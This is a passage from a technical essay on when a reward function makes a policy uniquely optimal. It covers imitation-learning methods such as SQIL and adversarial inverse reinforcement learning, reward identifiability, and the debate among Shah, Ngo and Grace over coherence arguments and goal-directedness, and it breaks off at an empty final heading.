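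Batra aims to show that the two environments have the same optimal actions for every state-only reward, so an observer who sees only those actions could not tell the environments apart. A reward that depends on the action can give them different optimal actions. For example, let the reward be 1 per step in state 1, with a penalty of 0.1 for taking $b$ in state 0, and set $\gamma=0.5$. Taking $b$ is worth the penalty in the first environment, where it raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 0.4, but not in the second, where it raises the chance by only 0.1.

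State-only rewards are usually less restrictive than these examples suggest. With two states, the only comparison is between state 0 and state 1, so at most two policies can qualify. With $n > 2$ states and two actions in each, all but two of the $2^n$ deterministic policies qualify if the transition probabilities in different states are unrelated. That is 6 out of 8 policies for three states and 1,022 out of 1,024 for ten.

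For each state, the difference between the transition probabilities of its two actions adds up to zero, so the $n$ differences lie in a space of only $n-1$ dimensions. Apart from rescaling, there is just one way to combine them so that they cancel. The signs of the coefficients in that combination determine one action in each state. The two policies that fail are the one that takes all of these actions and the one that takes the other action in every state. For three states, the differences correspond to three lines through a point in a plane, which divide the plane into six regions, one for each policy that qualifies.

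Suppose instead that in all ten states one action leads to A and the other to B. Only 2 of the 1,024 policies qualify, because the agent must prefer the same destination everywhere. So the demand rules out a lot when many states offer the same options, as in a game where the player can reach the same position by several routes, and little when each state has its own options.

Even the severe case depends on the options matching exactly. After a small random change to the transition probabilities, almost every excluded policy would normally be uniquely optimal for some reward. But that reward would have to make A and B almost equally valuable, so that the tiny differences between states decide the choice. A small error could then make a different policy optimal.

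### Unique from one starting state

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Their rewards depend only on the state. For each deterministic policy and a given starting state, they record the discounted number of visits to each state. They call this visit distribution non-dominated if some reward and some discount factor make it strictly better than every other visit distribution available from that start.

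Suppose an agent can stay in either of two states or move between them. Alternating for ever is dominated. At $\gamma=0.5$, its visit counts are one third of those for staying put plus two thirds of those for moving once and then staying. Its return is therefore always a weighted average of the other two returns and can't exceed both. The first section's table includes an example, in which the values from state 0 were 0 for "always stay", 1 for "always go to 1" and 2/3 for "always switch".

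However, alternating isn't always dominated. If the agent can stay in the first state but must leave the second as soon as it arrives, alternating is the only optimum whenever the second state has the higher reward, because it is the quickest way to keep returning to that state. Turner and colleagues include both arrangements in an example they use throughout their paper. So whether a state-only reward can single out a pattern of behaviour depends on what else the agent could have done.

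Turner and colleagues' test is more lenient than requiring uniqueness at every state. The policy "always stay" visits only the state it starts in, whether that is state 0 or state 1, and a reward for that state makes those visits strictly best. Each of the two visit distributions is therefore non-dominated from its own starting state, but no single reward makes both strictly best. The lenient test is enough for their purposes, since ignoring dominated visit distributions never changes the best achievable return.

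The following table combines the results for uniqueness at every state, assuming an ordinary MDP and the ordinary return.

| Reward may depend on | Policies that are optimal for some reward | Policies that are the only optimum for some reward |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | All | All deterministic policies |
| State only | All | Deterministic policies whose choices don't cancel: 2 of 4 in the running example, 4 of 256 with four freely connected states |

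### Putting the last action into the state

The lower right-hand cell of the table depends on what counts as a state. If each state records the agent's latest step as well as its position, the running example has four states: "stayed in 0", "moved from 0 to 1", "moved from 1 to 0" and "stayed in 1". A reward of 1 in the two states that record a move and 0 in the others depends only on the state, and it makes "always switch" the only optimal policy.

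The same method works for any MDP. The new state consists of the previous state, the last action and the current state, and the reward is 1 if the last action was the one $\pi$ takes in the previous state. This is the indicator reward delayed by one step. A deviation now reduces the return by $\gamma$ instead of 1, so for $\gamma>0$ every deterministic policy of the original MDP can again be made uniquely optimal.

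But the richer description also creates new policies. The running example now has 16 deterministic policies, because the agent can act differently depending on how it arrived, and only the four original ones can be uniquely optimal. For example, one new policy stays after each move and moves after each stay. The agent has the same two options in "stayed in 0" and "moved from 1 to 0", but this policy chooses differently between them, so no reward on the four new states can make it the only optimum. To single out any of the other 12 policies, we would also have to record the step before last.

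If we continue this way, the state eventually contains the entire history of states and actions. No two histories then lead to the same next history, so no two choices can cancel. Every deterministic policy qualifies, including those that depend on the whole past, and the distinction between state-only rewards and rewards for actions disappears.

### The same problem in theories of rational choice

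The philosopher James Dreier discussed this difficulty in 1996 for the axioms of decision theory. Under one axiom, a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should not prefer Z to X. Suppose someone takes an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple. They seem to violate the axiom, but they can reply that a banana refused for an apple is a different option from a banana chosen over a cherry, or that options chosen at different times are different. If we accept every distinction of this kind, the axiom no longer rules out any behaviour.

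This reply has the same effect as adding the last action to the state. Dreier's response, roughly, was to ask people whether they had in fact distinguished the options that way. Someone who had not could still be inconsistent. Their answers are evidence beyond behaviour, which is unavailable when a reward is inferred from a policy alone.

Readers of Shah's 2018 post argued about the same point. One accepted that a utility function over whole histories fits any behaviour, but thought Shah had answered a claim nobody meant to make. This reader said the original argument about superintelligent machines concerned utilities over world states, which are snapshots of the world at one time. With utilities over histories, even the standard example of irrationality, an agent that keeps paying to go from A to B to C and back to A, may have a utility function that favours B at one time, C at the next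 and A at the one after.

Shah agreed about the circular example and about what the original argument had intended. But he objected that the theorem about expected utility applies equally to states and to histories, so the restriction to states is an extra assumption, which may be reasonable but which the theorem doesn't justify. Another reader proposed a model in which the environment's states contain no log of the agent's actions. Shah similarly asked why one should expect an AI system to have preferences over such states.

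He also doubted that world states would be restrictive enough unless they were coarse descriptions that kept only the features people care about. The four-state version of the running example supports this doubt. A complete physical snapshot of a room with a twitching robot would include the wear on the robot's motors and the contents of its memory. A utility function over such snapshots could reward the traces of past twitches, but one that depended only on whether the room was clean could not.

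## What happens when such a reward is used for training or carried into a new environment?

Both constructions assume that the designer knows the policy in every state. Someone who wants a machine to copy a driver has only recordings, which cover only the states the driver visited. The simplest way to use them is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the demonstrated actions with supervised learning. A clone that makes a small mistake can drift into a state the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make a bigger one. Several researchers have tried to fix this by turning the recordings into a reward and letting the learner practise.

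### Paying 1 for demonstrated steps

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses a reward close to the indicator reward. Its learner estimates the value of each action and chooses among actions with a softmax. The learner's memory starts with demonstrated steps, each with a reward of 1. The learner then adds its own steps with a reward of 0, and each round of training draws equally from both.

The learner's own steps receive a reward of 0 even when they match the demonstrator's, so the average reward for a demonstrated action falls as the learner improves, from 1 to ½ by the time the learner takes that action as often as the demonstrator does. Reddy and colleagues found that this did no harm if they stopped training once the learner's value estimates had settled.

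Reddy and colleagues tested their method on a car-racing game in which the learner sees only images. In the demonstrations, the car starts parallel to the track. When the learner started the same way, it scored 704, the same as the expert, and behavioural cloning scored 698. When the car was instead turned 90 degrees at the start, which never happens in the demonstrations, the learner scored 375, compared with 480 for the expert and −45 for behavioural cloning. The cloned policy tended to drive straight off into the grass.

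A second test used a game about landing a spacecraft, again with starting positions that appear nowhere in the demonstrations. The table gives each learner's success rate over its best 100 consecutive episodes during training, which makes all of them look better than they were overall.

| Learner | Usual starts | New starts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of 1 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| The same with $\gamma=0$ | 0.84 | 0.41 |
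| The same without practice of its own | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.93 | 0.07 |

In the row with $\gamma=0$, the agent ignores future rewards. This would do no harm under the full indicator reward, but here it halves the success rate from new starts, because most of the states the agent meets there have no rewarded action.

A simplified version shows why looking ahead helps. Suppose the reward is 1 for demonstrated steps and 0 otherwise, the process never ends, and the demonstrations cover everything the demonstrator does from its usual starting states. With $\gamma=0.9$, a state on the demonstrated path is worth 10, a state one step away is worth 9, and a state two steps away is worth 8.1, so the best action off the path is the one that leads back soonest. With $\gamma=0$, all actions off the path are equally good.

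So the reward singles out a policy off the path (apart from ties between equally short routes back), but it may not be the demonstrator's. A driver who leaves the road might stop and call for help, but if the recordings contain no accidents, the reward makes it optimal to steer straight back, which was the right thing to do in the racing game.

Reddy and colleagues had not proved that their learner would visit states as often as the expert does, even with unlimited demonstrations.

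### A guarantee for deterministic experts

*Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) proposed a reward that is computed from an estimate of the support of the expert's policy, made from the demonstrations, and stays fixed during training. With finitely many states and actions, this amounts to a reward of 1 for every state-action pair in the demonstrations and 0 for every other pair. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021) provided the theory this method had lacked.

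The guarantee concerns the average reward per step over a long run. It assumes that the expert is deterministic, and that the expert and the learner each settle into a long-run pattern of visits that doesn't depend on where they start. The expert's mixing time $\tau_{\text{mix}}$ measures how many steps this takes. Suppose there are $n$ states and the demonstrations contain at least

$$N=\max\Big\{800\,n,\;450\log\frac{2}{\delta}\Big\}\,\frac{\tau_{\text{mix}}^3}{\eta^2}$$

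steps. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, a learner that maximises the reward has long-run frequencies within $\eta$ of the expert's. (The distance is the largest difference in the frequency of any set of state-action pairs.) Under any other reward between 0 and 1, including the one the expert actually cared about, the learner earns at most $\eta$ per step less than the expert.

The proof first asks how much the expert would earn. With enough data, only a small fraction $\kappa$ of the expert's steps fall outside the demonstrations, so the expert earns $1-\kappa$ per step and the best learner earns at least as much. Since the expert is deterministic, the learner agrees with it whenever it earns a 1. After a long enough run of agreement, the learner visits states about as often as the expert does. But each disagreement may put the learner somewhere unusual, and recovering takes time.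 Ciosek bounds the loss under the expert's own reward by

$$\kappa\,(1+4\tau_{\text{mix}}).$$

With a mixing time of 10, disagreeing on 1% of steps could cost up to 0.41 per step, out of a maximum of 1.

With 100 states, a mixing time of 10, and $\eta=0.1$, the formula requires eight billion demonstrated steps. Ciosek warns that the bound can be very loose when the expert takes a long time to mix, and advises checking the assumptions before using the method where safety matters.

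The assumption of a deterministic expert is necessary. If the expert randomised, several actions in the same state would receive a reward of 1, and the learner could settle on any of them.

Ciosek's experiments used four simulated robots that hop, walk or run. Continuous movements never repeat exactly, so the reward was 1 minus the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated state-action pair. The proof doesn't cover this version, but in one of the tasks, learners' scores on the real task rose almost linearly with the artificial reward they earned. With 16 demonstrated episodes, every method tested except behavioural cloning worked well. Training the hopping robot with this reward took 99 minutes, compared with 214 for an adversarial method that also has to train a discriminator.

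### A log-policy reward from a cloned policy

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, use the log-policy reward. They first clone the demonstrator, which gives a policy $q$, and then pay

$$R(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{q(a|s)}{p(a|s)},$$

where $p$ chooses uniformly among the actions and $\alpha$ is a temperature. With finitely many actions, this is the log-policy reward for $q$ plus a constant.

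The constant makes the reward easy to interpret. For example, suppose there are four actions, $\alpha=1$, and the clone takes the demonstrated action with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.01. The demonstrated action then has a reward of 1.36, and each of the others has a reward of −3.22. In a state without demonstrations, the clone should give every action equal probability, so $q=p$ and every reward is 0.

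Training at temperature 1 would change nothing, even in states without demonstrations, where the clone acts at random. Watson and colleagues therefore train at a lower temperature. The resulting distortion is useful here because it draws the agent towards demonstrated states, where the clone is more predictable. At temperature 1, the reward and entropy bonus total 1.39 per step in every state. At temperature 0.5, they total 1.36 in a demonstrated state and 0.69 elsewhere, so the agent gains by returning to demonstrated states.

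Watson and colleagues trained on calm conditions in two small environments with known transition probabilities, then added a random disturbance they call wind. The first environment has several goals, and the agent can start anywhere. The second has one start, one goal and one forbidden state.

| Environment | Expert | Clone | Trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several goals, calm | 0.266 | 0.200 | 0.257 |
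| Several goals, windy | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.107 |
| One goal, calm | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 |
| One goal, windy | 0.052 | 0.002 | 0.044 |

The last two rows support the method. With a single starting point, the demonstrations follow a narrow path, and the clone matches the expert perfectly until the wind blows it off that path. Training on the reward closes most of the resulting gap between the clone and the expert. So does a method based on a simple classifier, which also scored 0.044.

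For robots with continuous states, it is hard to make the clone assign near-uniform probabilities to actions where it has no data. An ordinary neural network's outputs are arbitrary there, and it often assigns high probability to extreme actions, which would produce large rewards for actions nobody demonstrated. Watson and colleagues designed a network that returns to near-uniform probabilities away from the data, and they also corrected the reward during training so that the learner couldn't exploit the remaining errors. On tasks with a goal, they had to shift the rewards below zero to counter the survival bias.

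The method solved some complex control tasks from a single demonstration, where the clone alone was ineffective. But on a task that involved using camera images to fit a nut, a clone trained on many demonstrations failed, and so did the learner trained on its reward. Watson and colleagues say they don't yet understand when a clone is good enough to provide a useful reward.

### Rewards read from large models

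*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) extends the same idea to much larger models by adapting Watson and colleagues' algorithm to robot policies trained on demonstrations. It describes the log-policy reward as a shaped version of the true reward, with the same optimal policy. That holds if the clone matches the expert's soft-optimal policy and the dynamics stay the same, but if the clone has learned a mistake, the reward makes that mistake optimal too.

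The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports a finding that any language model trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) already contains a powerful general-purpose reward model. Part of this follows from the mathematics. Writing text is an MDP in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, so any model that gives every token a positive probability is the only soft-optimal policy for its own log-policy reward. Whether this reward is powerful is an empirical question.

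Without discounting, the log-policy rewards for a response add up to the log probability that the model produces it. So responses that the model was already more likely to produce get a higher total reward. Training the same model on this reward at the matching temperature leaves it unchanged. At half that temperature, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, which helps only if the more likely responses were better.

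The ranking also favours short responses. A ten-token response scores −6.9 in total if each token has a probability of 0.5, while a hundred-token response scores −22.3 even if each token has a probability of 0.8.

A variant uses the model's raw scores for each token, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If we treat these scores as $Q(s,a)$, the reward they imply is $Q(s,a)-V(s')$, where $s'$ is the text with the new token added and $V$ is zero once the response ends. Reddy and colleagues use the discounted form of this formula in their analysis. For individual tokens, this reward can be very different from the original one. Summed over a complete response, however, the two differ only by $V$ at the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt, so the ranking of responses doesn't change.

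By contrast, *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) trains a separate classifier on a model's internal representations and uses the classifier's output as a reward. Such a classifier can pick up information that the model's token probabilities don't reflect, so these limits don't apply to it.

### A blocked corridor

In the racing and landing games, the learner started somewhere new but the rules stayed the same. These rewards transfer less well when the same actions lead to different states.

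Suppose an agent has to get from S to G. There are two corridors: a short one through L that takes two steps, and a long one through R1 and R2 that takes three. The agent can stay at G once it gets there. The given policy goes left from S to L and otherwise takes the shortest way to G. Then somebody locks the door between S and L, so an agent that goes left at S stays where it is.

The table compares the indicator reward for the given policy with a reward of 1 for every step in G. For each reward, it shows what an agent at S earns with $\gamma=0.9$ if it always goes left there, and what it earns if it goes right and then follows the given policy.

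| Reward | Door | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Open | 10 | 9 |
| Indicator | Locked | 10 | 9 |
| Being in G | Open | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| Being in G | Locked | 0 | 7.29 |

Under the indicator reward, the optimal actions don't depend on where they lead, so the agent does best to keep pushing against the locked door forever. If it is rewarded for being in G instead, it takes the long way round.

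The same thing happens with the log-policy reward. If the given policy goes left at S with probability 0.9, the soft-optimal agent still goes left with that probability after the door is locked. It eventually escapes, but only because it goes right one time in ten, and on average it tries the locked door nine times first.

Even a reward that comes from the destination can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the reward for G in the old corridor is shaped with the values of the states, so that the reward for each action equals its advantage. Going left at S then gives 0 and going right gives −0.81. As long as the door is open, this reward has the same optimal policy as the original. But if the designer stores these numbers in a table and uses them after the door is locked, the agent stays at the door, because pushing left still gives 0 at every step, while going right gives −0.81 and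 no later reward makes up for it.

The problem arises because the reward stores the shaping term for the old next state. If the designer recalculates the term from the state the agent actually reaches, each push against the door gives a reward of −0.81, because the agent has not moved closer to G. Pushing forever then gives a total discounted reward of −8.1, compared with −0.81 for going right once, so the agent goes right.

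### Learned rewards in changed environments

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem with learned rewards. They use a discriminator of the form

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and $f$ is the reward being learned. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator can no longer tell them apart and outputs ½ everywhere. This requires $e^f=\pi$, so $f$ is exactly the log-policy reward for the expert's policy. The training procedure arrives at the construction from the earlier section without anyone intending it.

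To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into a state-only reward $g(s)$ and a shaping term $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ that depends on the state actually reached. After training, they keep only $g$. They prove that a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour in one environment also gives the right behaviour under any other dynamics, provided that the true reward depends only on the state and the original environment satisfies a condition that links all its states together. Conversely, only a state-only reward can give the right behaviour under all dynamics. The guarantee doesn't apply if the expert also cares about its actions, for instance because some use more fuel.

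The first experiment used random MDPs with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and an agent trained on the recovered reward with new transition probabilities did as well as one trained on the true reward. An agent trained on the reward from the state-action version did only slightly better than one acting at random.

Their second test is a physical version of the corridor. A point moves through a small maze, and they then move the wall so that the point must pass it on the right instead of the left. Only the agent trained on their state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Agents trained on state-action rewards took the old path, which was now blocked. A policy that GAIL, a standard adversarial method, learned by imitation in the original maze scored −29.9. An older reward-learning method scored −40.2 with state-action rewards and −41.8 with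 state-only ones.

For the third test, they trained a four-legged simulated "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The scores in the new body were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| Fu and colleagues, state-only | 130.3 |
| Older method, state-only | −43.4 |
| Older method, state-action | −44.8 |
| Policy copied with GAIL | −58.8 |

With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl forwards on its two good legs. With the other methods, it didn't move forward. Training on the true reward still gave more than twice the score of training on the state-only one. The older method's results also show that making the reward state-only isn't enough if the method can't learn a good reward.

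Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On an unmodified running task, Fu and colleagues' method scored 1,840 with a state-action reward, slightly above the expert's 1,811, but 892 with a state-only reward. This fits the previous section's result that state-only rewards can't single out every policy, though training difficulties may also have contributed. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still describes transfer to new dynamics as a key challenge, and lists several later methods that try to improve on Fu and colleagues' method.

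### Identifying the reward from several environments

A change of environment can also help an observer tell apart rewards that were indistinguishable before. If somebody locks the door and the agent in the corridor then goes right, the indicator reward no longer explains its behaviour well.

Cao and colleagues show how far a soft-optimal agent's behavior determines its reward, assuming that the observer knows the agent's action probabilities, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature. Observing the agent in one environment with one discount factor leaves one free number per state in the reward. If the observer sees the same agent, with the same reward, under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments, the reward is determined up to a constant.

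The running two-state example shows how a second discount factor helps distinguish rewards that produce the same policy. An earlier section gave two rewards under which the agent chooses each state half the time at $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$. The first, the log-policy reward, is −0.69 for every action. The second adds 2 to this in state 1 and subtracts 1 for choosing to go there. At $\gamma=0.9$, an agent with the first reward still chooses each state half the time, but an agent with the second goes to state 1 with probability 0.69, because the larger discount factor gives more weight to the higher rewards there.

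An observer can work backwards from these figures. Let $x$ be the extra immediate reward for choosing state 1 and $y$ the extra value of being there. In this example, $y$ has to be the same at both discount factors, because the agent acts alike in both states. The log-odds of going to state 1 are 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.8 for 0.69, so

$$x+0.5y=0,\qquad x+0.9y=0.8.$$

The only solution is $x=-1$ and $y=2$.

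For the general case, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* writes the reward in terms of each environment's policy and sets the two expressions equal:

$$\lambda\log\pi_1(a|s)+v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s'|s,a)v_1(s')=\lambda\log\pi_2(a|s)+v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T_2(s'|s,a)v_2(s').$$

With $n$ states, the unknowns are the $2n$ values in $v_1$ and $v_2$. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so the equations can determine at most $2n-1$ of them. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when $2n-1$ of the equations are independent, which a computer can check by calculating the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. With three experts, $3n-1$ of the equations must be independent.

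Locking a door does not change the environment enough. Suppose the agent in the corridor can also step back from each position, including from G to L. With five states, the test requires nine independent conditions, but the open and locked corridors supply only six. Locking the door changes only the connection between S and L, so the observer learns how much more the agent values one than the other, while three other differences in value remain unknown.

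Two discount factors in the open corridor do pass the test. With two actions, the test requires the differences between their transition probabilities, one for each state, to span $n-1$ dimensions. In the corridor they span four, as required. The previous section's example, in which one action leads to A and the other to B from all ten states, fails because all ten differences are the same and span only one dimension instead of the required nine. The same condition determines whether an observer can identify an expert's reward from that expert alone, if the reward depends only on the state.

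In some environments, an observer can't identify the reward from any number of experts. For example, if the state includes the weather and the agent can't affect it, a bonus for rainy days changes no decision, so the experts' behaviour can't reveal whether the agent receives one. But the same work gives conditions under which a reward that fits two experts produces the right behaviour in a third environment, even when the observer can't identify the true reward.

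Collecting the observations may be harder than doing the mathematics. Watson and colleagues point out that someone teaching one robot one task usually has only one environment and one discount factor. Estimated transition probabilities are also a problem, because a tiny error in them can change a matrix's rank.

If an agent's action probabilities stay the same in two environments that pass the test, the log-policy reward is the only reward that fits both, up to a constant. An agent that merely repeats its old habits can therefore be told apart from one that pursues a destination. Some pairs of behaviours fit no single reward. Suppose the agent in the two-state example tosses a fair coin in both states at $\gamma=0.5$, but at $\gamma=0.9$ goes to state 1 with probability 0.69 from state 0 and 0.5 from state 1. Each action leads to the same place from either state, so only the immediate reward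 could make the agent's preference differ between the states, and it would have made the same difference at $\gamma=0.5$.

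## Does strict optimality change what the vacuity claim establishes?

The claim that any behaviour maximises some reward can mean three different things. Each has its own proof and answers a different objection.

| Statement | Reward that proves it | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One reward makes every policy optimal | The constant reward | "A system that maximises a reward must prefer some behaviour to other behaviour." |
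| Every policy is optimal for some reward | The constant reward again | "Some behaviour is too erratic to maximise anything." |
| Every policy in a stated class is the only optimum of some reward | The indicator reward for deterministic policies, or the log-policy reward for full-support policies if the objective includes an entropy bonus | "The result rests on ties." |

A proof that one reward makes every policy optimal needn't show that each policy is uniquely optimal for some reward, or vice versa. With state-only rewards, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, but in some environments hardly any policy is uniquely optimal for any such reward. With an entropy bonus, no reward makes every policy optimal, but every full-support policy is uniquely optimal for some reward.

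Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed a problem with ties in an essay on Shah's post. If an agent may choose freely between options it ranks equally, an agent that is indifferent to everything counts as coherent whatever it does. Ngo considered ruling out preferences with too much indifference, but he disliked having to judge how much was too much. Requiring a unique optimum avoids that judgement because it allows no ties. This rules out the constant reward, but every deterministic policy is still uniquely optimal under its own indicator reward, so the vacuity claim still holds for all of them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* already makes the strict claim that, whatever an agent does, some utility function rates the resulting history "higher than any other history".

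Under the ordinary return, requiring strict optimality excludes policies that randomise, but this has little to do with whether an agent has a purpose. A robot that replays a fixed sequence of twitches meets the requirement if the state includes its place in the sequence, while a courier who tosses a coin to choose between two equally short routes does not.

### What an observer learns from the reward

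If an observer is told that a deterministic agent is the only maximiser of some reward, but not which reward, the observer can't rule out any deterministic policy. Being told the reward may help. The observer still learns nothing from the constant reward, but can use the indicator reward to predict every action in every state. So a unique optimum makes a large difference to what an observer can learn from the reward. However, writing down the indicator reward requires already knowing the policy, so reading the policy off the reward table only recovers what the table's author put in.

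On a 10×10 grid without obstacles, where an agent can move in four directions, an arbitrary deterministic policy takes 200 bits to write down, because it specifies one of four moves for each of 100 cells. A reward for reaching a particular cell, where the episode ends, takes only $\log_2 100\approx6.6$ bits.

The reward for reaching a cell leaves many ties. In the 81 cells outside the target's row and column, two moves shorten the route. In the 18 other cells of that row and column, only one move does, and in the target itself all four moves are equally good. That makes $2^{81}\times4=2^{83}$ optimal policies, so the reward determines 117 of the 200 bits needed to specify a policy.

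| Reward | Bits to write it down | Optimal policies | Bits settled | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | $2^{200}$ | 0 | 0 |
| Indicator reward for an arbitrary policy | 200 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Reach a given cell | 6.6 | $2^{83}$ | 117 | 110 |
| Reach a given cell, with a small charge for each vertical move | 6.6 | 4 | 198 | 191 |

(In the last row, an agent that discounts later costs puts off its vertical moves, so it always travels along the row first.)

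All policies tie under the constant reward, whereas the indicator reward has a unique optimum, but neither reward saves any bits. The reward for reaching a cell saves 110 bits even though an enormous number of policies tie for optimal. A unique optimum is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a reward to be a useful summary of behaviour.

Strict optimality matters when it is combined with a limit on the length of the reward's description. Fewer than $2^{20}$ descriptions, about a million, are shorter than 20 bits. If each describes a reward with only one optimal policy, they cover at most about a million policies, which is fewer than one in $10^{54}$ of the policies on this grid. So the claim that an agent is the only maximiser of a reward this short excludes almost every policy. If the agent need not be the only maximiser, the claim excludes nothing, because every policy is optimal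 under a constant reward, and that reward's description is about as short as one can be. If uniqueness is required but length is not limited, the claim excludes no deterministic policy.

These figures leave out the bits needed to describe the grid and a method for finding short routes. A computer program that does both could easily take more than 200 bits, so on a small grid, listing the moves may take fewer bits. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, an arbitrary policy takes two million bits and a target cell takes 20, so the length of the program hardly matters.

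### Utility functions as compact descriptions

Shah has similarly described the expected utility theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Listing someone's choice between every pair of $N$ outcomes takes $N(N-1)/2$ entries. If the choices contain no cycles, a ranking of the outcomes holds the same information. For ten outcomes, the list takes 45 bits, one per pair, and the ranking takes about 22. If the options include lotteries over the outcomes, there are infinitely many pairs, but the theorem shows that $N$ numbers are still enough if the choices obey its axioms. Shah stresses that these numbers can be anything, so the theorem can't predict what goals a machine will have.

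Using whole histories as the outcomes removes the saving in length, because Shah's utility for a fixed policy then needs an entry for the policy's action after every history, which makes it as long as the policy itself.

Compactness also affects how much a small error in the reward changes the optimal policy. If we move the 1 to a different action in one state of an indicator reward, the optimal policy changes only in that state. If we move the target cell to the opposite corner of the grid, the optimal moves change in almost every cell. Shah made a related point about the worry that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. A utility function that assigns 1 instead of 0 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe is slightly wrong but not dangerous. The worry is about errors in high-level concepts, which affect many decisions at once.

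For the same reason, Shah expects that a machine which explicitly stores a utility function and maximises it will usually behave as if it had goals, since a function that fits in its memory has to be fairly simple. The researcher who had corrected Shah's construction, and who co-wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, thought that this rescued much of the original argument, because a policy that responds arbitrarily to each history would need a look-up table larger than the physical universe. With one yes-or-no observation per step, an agent faces more than $10^{80}$ possible histories after 266 steps, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shah answered that a randomly twitching robot doesn't need such a table.

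Limiting the length of the reward function does not rule out policies that lack goals. On a grid, the policy "always go left" takes two bits to specify, and so does a reward of 1 for going left. An agent that follows this policy has no more of a goal than a wheel rolling downhill, yet its policy is the only one that maximises that reward.

### Comparing a goal with a reflex

Fernandez, in a reply to Shah, proposed comparing explanations instead of limiting their length. One program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement and pick the one with the highest utility. Both predict equally well, but the second is much longer. Fernandez calls a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as a maximiser, or, in a looser version, if modelling it as a maximiser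 is the most practical way for a particular observer to predict it. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves more easily by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

The indicator reward fails this test, even though it has a unique optimum. A program that predicts an agent by maximising its indicator reward must contain both the policy and the instructions for maximising. A program that runs the policy directly makes the same predictions and is shorter.

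Shah objected mainly to the looser version, because it depends on who is doing the predicting. Many of his relatives treat their laptops as if the laptops had goals, and this may well be their best model given what they know, but it doesn't make the laptops likely to take over the world. The shortest-program version avoids this difficulty, but no general method can find the shortest program. Another reader pointed out that to find out whether a proposed AI system is best modelled as a maximiser, someone would have to work out how it behaves, and they could then check directly whether it deceives people.

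### What the agent itself prefers

Grace makes two objections to Shah that do not depend on ties. One is that a fact can change the probabilities of behaviours without excluding any of them. In the two-state example, the random rewards of an earlier section make "always stay" optimal only 13.4% of the time, compared with 25% if all four deterministic policies were equally likely. An observer who learns that the agent maximises a reward drawn in this way gains only about 0.06 bits of information. If the random reward depends only on the state, the observer gains one bit, because only two of the four policies remain. How much an observer learns from "maximises some reward" therefore depends on which rewards they considered likely beforehand.

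Grace's other objection is that a utility function can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly without being what motivates the agent. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and later accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for no more than the $5 membership offered. An indicator reward makes this series of purchases the only optimum. But if the program wants both better memberships and to save money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason, by its own standards, to change its behaviour. An observer who trusted the indicator reward would expect it to keep wasting money.

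Grace also expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average. A creature that values a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure near twelve, and is much less likely to develop a taste for one exact sequence of trades. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis and notes that the pressure may be weak, since humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

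Shah replied that this wasn't the view he had attacked. He thinks the argument works if an agent cares about something and what it cares about is likely to be simple. He doubted the earlier step, from "this system is intelligent" to "this system cares about something", and gave the language model GPT-3 as an example of a system that may not fit the second description. In the discussion under her post, Grace suggested separating systems that weakly have goals, in that some outcomes sometimes influence what they do, from systems that pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted this distinction. Neither claimed to know how strong the pressure is between the two.

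Ngo replied to Grace that nobody yet knows what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility internally, though he did not call her claim false. In a footnote, Grace tentatively describes a preference as something that tends to produce actions which favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. To Ngo, this defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's construction applies to it again.

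Ngo compared utility to a video game character's health points. One can prove theorems about health points, and they are obviously related to health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go badly wrong. Another reader replied that a score that provably helped doctors decide whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if nobody had defined "damage" exactly. Ngo accepted this for deciding whom to treat, but not for designing livers.

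Unique optimality can't settle this disagreement, because it is a relation between a reward and a policy that an observer can establish without looking inside the agent.

### Whether training selects for outcomes

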